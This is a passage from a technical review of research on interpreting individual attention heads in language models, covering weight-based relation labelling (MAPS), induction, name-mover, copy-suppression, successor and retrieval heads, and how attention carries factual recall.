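To see whether the scores predict what heads write, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They converted each head's output at the last token into token scores and checked whether "London" was among the top $k$. Repeating this for every pair gives a second relation score, based on actual outputs, which they correlated with the first across all the heads in the model. In one version of the test, heads could attend only to the source word. In the other, attention worked normally. These are some of the correlations for Llama-3.1 8B:

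| Relation | Attention only to the source | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location ("chef" to "kitchen") | 0.44 | 0.45 |

When a head attends only to the source word, the main difference between the two scores comes from what earlier layers have added at that position. The high correlations suggest that these additions usually don't change which relation a head implements.

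With normal attention, the head can also pick up other words, and the correlation for last letters drops by almost half. Elhelo and Geva think some heads may do different things depending on the context. Pythia 12B has a similar drop for plain copying, from 0.89 to 0.60. The figures for work to location are low because no head in Llama-3.1 8B scores above 0.10 for that relation, which leaves little to predict.

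A head's measured score can depend heavily on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 8 has a name-copying score of 0.88 when computed from its weights. Its measured score is only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt with two examples of names being repeated. The weights are the same in both cases, so the label "name copying" describes what the head can do when it attends to a name.

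The pairs contain only single tokens, but the scores also predict what heads do with longer names. Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs for 11 relations, in which the source has several tokens but the target is still a single token. They measured head outputs at the source's last token in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below the one for single-token sources. For country to capital in Pythia 12B with normal attention, it was 0.87 for the longer sources and 0.85 for single tokens.

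### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the models need these heads. They gave each model a task that requires the relation, such as completing "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. They removed up to 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), stopping earlier if accuracy reached zero or no head with a positive score remained. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads.

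| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
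| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Pythia 12B, removing the capital heads left accuracy on control tasks, which require other relations, at about 0.90, so the damage was specific to the relation. This is strong evidence that a ranking based only on weights can find heads the model depends on for a task. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the threshold for country to capital, and more than half of the 75 heads removed were below it.

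The effects were often smaller in Llama-3.1, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than for random heads and for control tasks. When removing 154 heads doesn't affect pronouns at all, either other components can perform the same function or those heads weren't performing it on this prompt.

In the smaller models, it is harder to tell how specific the effects are. A control task qualified only if fewer than 15 per cent of the removed heads also implemented its relation, and the sets of heads for different relations overlap so much in these models that some relations had no qualifying task. Removing GPT-2 xl's 54 heads for "year to following year" also reduced accuracy on the one available control task, from 0.71 to 0.45.

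Even a large, specific drop doesn't prove that a head performs the operation in its label. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined arithmetic and similar tasks in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads impaired addition and subtraction of clock times. Restoring the leading head's output during the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. If that head carried the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

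The transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but an output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the head seems to carry general information about the prompt. Quirke selected the heads by ablation rather than with MAPS, but a capital head could have the same problem. The accuracy of 0.00 in Pythia 12B shows only that the model needs the group of heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, 2025) found that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads, which is another reason not to treat the group's result as a test of each label.

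### The map of six models

In all six models, most labelled heads are in the middle and upper layers. Name copying, comparatives and first letters each have relatively many heads in at least five of the models, while hardly any head maps a word to its homophone. The highest score for a given relation is similar across models, but the other heads have a wide range of scores. There is no clear gap between heads that implement a relation and heads that don't, so the number of capital heads, for example, depends on the threshold.

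Many heads have several labels. In GPT-2 xl, 38 per cent of the heads with a label implement relations from more than one category, compared with 29 per cent in Phi-2, 20 per cent in both Pythia models and 11 per cent in both Llama-3.1 models. These figures leave out heads whose relations all fall in one category, such as country to capital and country to language. Elhelo and Geva note that the share generally falls as models get larger. But Llama-3.1 8B has the same share as the 70B model, perhaps because both use grouped-query attention. The models also differ in vocabulary and $k$, so size may not be the cause.

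Between 20 and 36 per cent of the labelled heads lower the score of at least one relation's targets. In Llama-3.1, heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one head raises the target's score and another lowers it. Some similarity is expected because these heads share their value vectors.

The map also includes heads that earlier studies had missed. In GPT-2 small, MAPS finds the three name movers and two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified by intervention. It also finds 21 other name-copying heads, six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. Elhelo and Geva checked the ones that Wang and colleagues hadn't classified, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the heads' scores and their outputs when the heads attended only to the name. So these heads copy names, but perhaps not on the task Wang and colleagues studied. In GPT-2 medium,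 MAPS finds 31 name-copying heads and 15 capital heads beyond those in earlier work by Merullo and colleagues.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* criticises the practice of naming heads because it produces an ever-growing list of types that doesn't show how heads are related. The paper instead labels the singular vectors of a head's weights, which gives each head several labels. The objection also applies to MAPS, although its relation scores do measure how strongly a head implements each relation.

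### Finding patterns without a list of relations

A list of 20 relations can't cover everything heads do, and in GPT-2 xl it left most heads without a label. Elhelo and Geva therefore developed another procedure that starts from the tokens a head affects most. For a token with embedding $e_t$, they define the saliency ratio

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_tW_VW_O \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

Suppose a head turns an embedding of length 4 into an output of length 2, and an embedding of length 2 into an output of length 1.5. The ratios of output length to embedding length are 0.5 and 0.75, so the token with the shorter output ranks higher. Dividing by embedding length makes sense because the model normalises the residual stream before a head reads it, so a longer embedding gives a token no advantage.

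Dar and colleagues had looked at the largest entries of $M$, but these tend to involve tokens with long embeddings and may all come from a few rows. In GPT-2 xl, the sets that the two procedures select for a head share, on average, only 1 per cent of their combined entries.

For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens with the highest saliency ratios and listed the five tokens each one promotes most. They gave the lists to GPT-4o and asked it to describe the clearest pattern or to answer "Unclear".

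| Head | Examples from its list | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, layer 16, head 11 | "week" to "months"; "month" to "year"; "years" to "decade" | Longer periods of time |
| Pythia 6.9B, layer 15, head 3 | "Roosevelt" to "1943"; "Edison" to "1920" | Years linked to historical figures |
| Pythia 6.9B, layer 22, head 13 | "retinal" to "eye"; "caries" to "dental" | Parts of the body linked to medical terms |
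| GPT-2 xl, layer 26, head 2 | "Jedi" to "lightsaber"; "Klingon" to "starship" | Science fiction and fantasy |

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads. The rate was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60 per cent in the earliest and last layers. Of the patterns in 107 heads, 38 per cent were semantic (like those in the table), 36 per cent were algorithmic (such as capitalising a word) and 26 per cent were linguistic (such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition").

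### How reliable are the descriptions?

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. They counted a pattern as present only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 rows. In 80 per cent of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. It described a pattern in 95 per cent of the heads that had one.

In 87 per cent of its failures, or about 17 per cent of all the heads in the sample, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. It described a pattern for 62 per cent of heads overall, so roughly a quarter of its descriptions probably don't match any visible pattern. GPT-4o is therefore more likely to be right when it answers "Unclear" than when it describes a pattern.

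The students compared the descriptions only with the lists, not with the model's behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) classify this check as a test of plausibility in their survey of automatic labelling, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. They warn that such descriptions vary with the prompt and the model that writes them, and are often too broad. In a more common test, another language model uses the description to predict when the component is active. For neurons, these predictions have often been poor. When Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions had a correlation of 0.8 or more between predicted and actual activity.

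A description can also match the list and still be a poor summary of the head. The 30 tokens are less than 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary, and a head with a striking effect on medical terms may do something else on ordinary text. The lists omit the tokens whose scores the head lowers most.

One way to test a label is to use it to change what the model does. Basile and colleagues do this with labels based on head outputs instead of weights. On general-knowledge questions, their method labels one head in Mistral-7B with the tokens "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another with mostly numbers. They rank heads for a concept by how much of the variation in each head's output a list of related words can explain. Using a list of toxic words, they selected 32 heads and reversed the sign of their outputs. The number of toxic responses fell to 66 per cent of the original on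 one set of prompts and 49 per cent on another. When they reversed random heads instead, it was 113 and 95 per cent. Their method requires running the model, and its labels depend on the chosen prompts.

MAPS can describe only operations that link one token to another, so it can't describe idioms or operations based on position. It also leaves out a head's biases. Elhelo and Geva suspect that the early layers are hard to label because they compute general features for later layers to use, rather than words for the final prediction.

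### Labelling where a head attends

MAPS uses only the OV side of a head, so its labels don't cover what makes a capital head attend to a country. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, label the other side by having a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They recorded attention patterns on a collection of simple stories and gave summaries of the largest weights to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. They then scored each program by how well its predicted weights $\hat A$ matched the real weights $A$:

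$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program puts all of it on the first, the score for that row is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 0.67. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 0.69 in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for another head.

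A program can replace the attention pattern it describes, which a written description cannot do. Hayes and colleagues replaced more and more heads in this way, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it more than tenfold by the time 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced.

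Some of this success comes from easy cases. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token, and a program that does the same will match them well. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs worked no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. In GPT-2, early layers were again harder to fit than later ones, although this method doesn't require a head's output to be readable as tokens.

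A single label may also be too simple for a head's attention pattern. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to a token 9 to 16 places back. It excludes attention sinks, which are positions that can absorb a head's unneeded attention. For the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. But most of these operations are defined by distance, so a head that always attended to the subject of a sentence would also look like a mixture, because the distance to the subject varies.

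## Which kinds of heads have been identified by the tokens they write?

Researchers had named several kinds of head individually before anyone tried to label all the heads in a model at once. The names mostly describe how a head changes the score of a token it attends to, or of a related token. The evidence for some kinds includes an attention pattern, an analysis of the weights and an ablation, while others have only part of that evidence.

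### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the head attends to "on". Elhage and colleagues found these heads in their two-layer toy models. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the heads attend to the start of the text and do nothing.

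To attend to "sat", the head needs to know that the token before it was "cat", and the embedding of "sat" doesn't contain that information. A head in the first layer supplies it by attending one position back and writing what it finds there to the residual stream. Write $W'_VW'_O$ for this previous-token head's OV matrix, and $W_QW_K^\top$ for the induction head's QK matrix. The relevant part of the attention score is, up to a constant,

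$$e_{t_i}\,W_QW_K^\top\,\left(e_{t_{j-1}}W'_VW'_O\right)^\top$$

where $t_i$ is the current token and $t_{j-1}$ is the token just before the source position. If the matrices in the middle match each token with itself, the score is high wherever the previous token equals the current one. The induction head's own OV matrix then copies the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this use of an earlier head's output key composition. It requires at least two attention layers, so their one-layer models have no induction heads.

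Elhage and colleagues tested this account of induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Nothing in ordinary English helps to predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions. The heads' weights also supported the account, since both the OV matrix and the matrix that matches tokens had mostly positive eigenvalues, as copying and matching require. The researchers had picked out these heads because the heads read strongly from the previous-token head, but this didn't guarantee the result, since a strong connection could have had eigenvalues of either sign.

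*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses repeated random tokens to define induction heads in models of any size. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). The paper also argues that, including in large models, these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt.

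Copying one token at a time seems too limited to explain in-context learning, so later studies looked for heads with a similar attention pattern that write something less literal. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) examined InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. A semantic induction head attends to one word and raises the score of another word related to it by grammar or by a known fact. The paper identifies these heads by projecting what they write through the OV matrix and the unembedding. Following Elhage and colleagues, it describes the method as applying a head's QK and OV matrices to input embeddings, which is exact only in the first layer.

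Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words instead of tokens. These concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of words that the tokenizer has split, and they are responsible for tasks like translating single words. Ordinary induction heads are needed for text that can only be copied exactly, such as nonsense tokens. Ablating the ordinary induction heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied word for word, so the concept-level heads can evidently work without them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning, which would weaken the case that ordinary induction heads are important to it.

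### Name movers and path patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the correct name (Mary in this example) above the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

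They developed path patching to find the heads responsible. It compares a prompt with a version that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer, for example "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The procedure for one head is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, holding every head at its original output except the chosen one, whose output comes from the other prompt. The feed-forward blocks and normalisations are free to respond.
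3. Save what now arrives at a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver changed, let everything after it respond, and measure the lead of "Mary" over "John".

The other heads' outputs stay fixed in the second step, so the change can reach the receiver through feed-forward blocks but not through those heads. Path patching to the final residual stream therefore measures a slightly broader "direct effect" than direct logit attribution, which includes only what the head itself writes.

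Only a few heads had a large effect on the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the lead of "Mary" over the other name, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are called name mover heads. They attend mainly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attend to either name, the more they write in the direction of that name's unembedding vector (a correlation above 0.81).

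To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first feed-forward block and applied each head's OV matrix to it. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name is among the top five tokens. It was above 95 per cent for all three heads and below 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the scores of those names. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

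The copy score doesn't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", since they would copy either. By path patching to their queries, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer them away from "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and write two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The lead of "Mary" was then roughly

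$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model then preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, and a list of promoted tokens is a poor way to look for it, because a position isn't a word.

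If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The effect is in the predicted direction, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing anything about the heads.

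The study assigns roles to 26 heads in all. With every other head replaced by its average output, these 26 preserve 87 per cent of the model's average lead. The account is incomplete, however, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head version and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. Removing all three name movers reduced the full model's lead by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over.

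### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* examines what head 10.7 does across ordinary web text, a broader sample than the sentences about Mary and John. In those sentences, the head lowers the score of the right answer, which is puzzling because training ought to remove such a head. The paper describes the head's main role in three steps. First, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". Second, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love". Third, it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

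In web text, the pattern is common where the head matters most. The 5 per cent of predictions that the head helped most accounted for half of its total improvement. In a sample of these, 80 per cent met three conditions: a token from the text was in the logit lens's top ten at the head's input, that token was one of the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. For example, in a sentence about stopping "cocaine and", the next word is "alcohol" and the head suppresses a second "cocaine".

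The weights give similar results for what the head writes. *Copy Suppression* builds the token-to-token table with the first feed-forward block's output in place of the raw embedding, and measures how each token affects its own score. For 84.70 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most. When the head attended strongly to a token in web text, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 per cent of the time, so the table predicts the head's behaviour on real prompts fairly well.

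The claim about attention is less usual, because the head has to attend to whatever token the model is about to predict. A residual stream that predicts "love" should contain something like the unembedding vector of "love". The paper therefore used each token's unembedding vector as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when the query and keys were both computed from the first feed-forward block's output. This is evidence against another explanation, that the head attends to any token resembling the current one, which might produce the same matches because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. On real text the query contains more than an unembedding vector, and the paper acknowledges that its idealised setup doesn't fully describe how the head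 attends.

The most demanding test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the contributions from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the logit lens rates most likely to come next, and replaces the others with averages. For each source position $j$ that it keeps, with $u$ the unembedding vector of the token there, it replaces the vector the head would write by

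$$\min\left(0,\ \frac{v_jW_O\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\right)u$$

so the head can only push down the score of the token it attends to. Write $\bar D_{\text{keep}}$ for the average change in the model's predicted probabilities under this ablation, measured by KL divergence, and $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ for the change when the head's direct effect is replaced entirely by its average. The share of the head's effect explained is

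$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{keep}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}$$

which came to 76.9 per cent. Limiting only the source tokens kept 95.2 per cent, and limiting only the direction of the output kept 81.1 per cent. Most of what the description misses is therefore in what the head writes, not in where it attends.

The 76.9 per cent is an average weighted by how much the head changes each prediction. In the top percentile of predictions by that measure, the figure was 88.1 per cent, so the description works best where the head has most influence. The description covers only the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss, and doesn't explain when the suppression is strong or weak. Even so, few heads have had their whole role measured on ordinary text.

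It is still unclear why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, so the head may prevent high-loss mistakes, but *Copy Suppression* notes that this could be a side effect of undoing naive copying by earlier layers. The same attention test in GPT-2 medium identified two of the three heads that most lower the correct name's score. Copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, though more weakly.

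### Successor heads

When a successor head attends to "Monday", it promotes "Tuesday". The same head may also promote "February" when it attends to "January", and "3" when it attends to "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues looked for such heads in *Successor Heads* (2023), using eight kinds of ordered token. These were numerals up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviations of both, and letters. For each head, they built a token-to-token table in the same way as the one for head 10.7. They then checked whether, in each token's row, the correct successor had a higher score than any other token of the same kind. A head's successor score is the share of tokens that pass this check, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

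Chance can't explain such a score, since a random guess among days would be right one time in seven. But about two thirds of the tokens on the basic list are numerals, so a head could pass without handling days or months. Gould and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores for each kind of token in three models. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 has a successor score eight times that of the next-highest head.

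The table starts from the first feed-forward block's output, so that block might already have computed the successor. Gould and colleagues checked this by decoding the block's output with a trained version of the logit lens. The lens gave the successor less than 1 per cent of the time and instead gave common next words, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". The head therefore performs the step from "first" to "second".

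One head can handle several kinds of list because their tokens partly share a representation. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large set, to break down the feed-forward block's outputs. For numerals, the direction that mattered most to the head usually corresponded to the last digit, so "2", "32" and "172" share a direction. When they fed the head only the direction for one digit, it promoted numbers ending in the next digit. A classifier trained on numerals to recognise these last-digit classes also correctly classified 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, including month names and Roman numerals.

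They then subtracted the direction for 5 from the head's input for "fifth" and added the direction for 7. The head promoted "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head also promotes later items in a list more than earlier ones, and the digit directions don't include that bias. The edits didn't work for days or letters, although the head increments those too, so the digit directions are only part of the mechanism.

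To see whether the model uses the successor head on real text, Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered lists, such as items labeled (A) and (B) or footnotes in sequence. In all 64, the successor head had a larger direct effect on the correct next token than any other head. They take this as evidence that the head is necessary for numbered lists, but comparing direct effects doesn't show whether the model would get the next number wrong without it.

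### Retrieval heads that don't copy

In long documents, the answer to a question is often a word that doesn't occur in the relevant passage. The method that Gema and colleagues use to find heads for such questions, by comparing what a head adds to the answer's score from the passage and from the rest of the text, is called Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. Write $\phi_j$ for source position $j$'s share of the head's score for the correct token. If the passage has $n$ of the document's $N$ tokens, the head's LOCOS score is

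$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}}\phi_j\;-\;\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}}\phi_j$$

averaged over correct answers. Suppose a passage of 10 tokens in a document of 1,000 contributes 1.3, and the other 990 tokens together contribute 9.9. The second term is then 0.1, and the score is 1.2. A head that raised the answer's score equally from every position would score zero.

In Qwen3-8B, removing five LOCOS heads reduced the agreement between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.321. Removing five heads chosen by whether the token they attend to matches the generated token barely changed the agreement, to 0.406. When Gema and colleagues applied this matching test to the non-literal questions used for LOCOS, removing the five heads it ranked highest raised the agreement slightly, to 0.428.

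The same comparison using only attention weights works as well or better in some models but is less reliable. In Qwen3-32B, changing 50 heads selected by contribution reduced agreement to 0.077, while changing 50 selected by attention weight left it at 0.346.

The selected heads are fairly specific to retrieval. Removing them barely affected the models' arithmetic or recall of facts from training. On two tests that require combining information across a long text, removing them cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. Results were more mixed across two tests and six models, where removing LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve combinations. On one of these tests, removing heads from the matching test caused a larger drop in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

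The name "non-literal retrieval heads" is also slightly misleading. In five of the six models, removing these heads hurt performance even on questions whose answers the model could copy directly from the passage, though less than on the other questions. The selected group evidently includes heads that do both literal and non-literal retrieval.

### Heads that rule out moves in Sudoku

Token readings are easier to interpret when the vocabulary is small and every token has an exact meaning. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on written-out solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 3 by 3 box must contain each digit once. The model solves 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens, each for placing a particular digit in a particular cell, plus a few markers, so the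 list of tokens a head writes is a list of moves.

Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region of the Sudoku grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution to see which moves these heads promote after the model has read the starting clues. A head that covers three columns lowers the scores for placing a 5 in any column that already has one, and raises them in columns that don't. Heads that cover rows and boxes do the same for their regions.

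They then replaced the outputs of three heads with averages and measured how much the scores of illegal moves rose:

| Head | Region it covers | Change in its own region | Change in another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing the head makes illegal moves in its region more likely and illegal moves elsewhere slightly less likely. These changes appear in the model's final scores, so later layers didn't cancel the effect predicted from the tokens the head writes. The ablation tests only the suppression of illegal moves, not the promotion of legal ones, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't explain how the heads come to attend to their regions.

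Like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, these heads in the Sudoku model lower the scores of tokens because of something already in the text. Head 10.7 suppresses the token it attends to, whereas the Sudoku heads suppress moves that haven't occurred but conflict with one that has. For example, a 5 in row 1, column 1 rules out a 5 in row 2, column 1, which is a separate token in this model.

### One head, several names

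The first two names for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small reflect the text it was tested on more than the head itself. Wang and colleagues studied sentences with names and called it a negative name mover. On repeated random tokens, it is an "anti-induction" head because it lowers the score of the token that an induction head would promote. *Copy Suppression* found that it scores highest of all heads in GPT-2 small on both behaviors, and that across several models, heads that score highly on one tend to score highly on the other. In both cases, earlier heads predict a token that has already appeared, whether it is "Mary" or a random token, and head 10.7 suppresses it, which is why it is also called a copy suppression head.

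Testing a head on more text doesn't always lead to a single description. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages and looked at where its successor head improved the predictions. Incrementing accounted for 38 per cent of the improvement. Elsewhere, the head helped to complete an acronym, such as the "MT" in "Microsoft Test Manager (MTM)", promoted an item further along a list than the next one, or copied a token. The remaining 29 per cent of the improvement fit none of these categories. "Successor head" describes the head's most common use, but someone who had started with acronyms would have given it a different name and had equally good examples to support it.

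Wang and colleagues found that two heads in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9, pass the usual test for induction heads on repeated random tokens. At the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John", these heads attend to "went" and would normally promote it as the next word. But they help the model answer "Mary" through the S-inhibition heads, which use the output of 5.5 and 6.9, and of two heads that detect repeated tokens, to determine where "John" first occurred. When Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with ones that indicated a different position, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are correctly labelled induction heads, but neither the label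 nor the word they would normally promote explains what they contribute to the answer.

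## How do heads carry a fact from its subject to the predicted word?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine information from "Beats Music" with information from "is owned by" at the last position. Several heads and feed-forward blocks take part, so classifying each head doesn't explain how the model arrives at "Apple". Researchers have traced how this information reaches the last position by combining token lists with interventions.

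### Blocking attention between positions

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) first looked for the layers where information about the subject reaches the last position. They tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 CounterFact statements that each model completes correctly.

Their method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. For every head in a layer, they set the attention score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the weight $A_{ij}$ zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still one. A head that had put 0.6 of its attention on the subject and 0.4 elsewhere now puts all of it elsewhere, so knockout also increases how much the head reads from other positions.

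The experiments blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), because information blocked in one layer can get through in another nearby. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later. This was true whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

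Knockout can't stop information that has already moved. If an earlier layer copies information about "Beats Music" to the position of "owned", the last position can still get that information from "owned".

### What the model stores at the subject

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and found many words related to the subject. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the words for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". To measure how common such words were, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the lens's top 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent at the subject's last token, and was much lower at other positions.

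The embeddings supply only part of this. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a subject's token embeddings averaged a share of 19 per cent. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent. Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment.

The enriched vector contains associations as well as facts. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

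### Extracting the answer

Later attention layers then have to select one answer. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever an attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final prediction as its top token. This happened in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL for 68.2 per cent of the statements. The figure is based on the summed output of all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't measure how often a single head writes the answer.

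They repeated the count while restricting where the last position could attend:

| Positions available to the last position | Statements with an extraction |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| All except the subject's last token | 37.7% |
| All except the whole subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the first token of the text | 0% |

The zero in the last row shows that the match doesn't happen by default, even with 48 layers where it could. The feed-forward blocks also extract answers, but only for 31.3 per cent of the statements.

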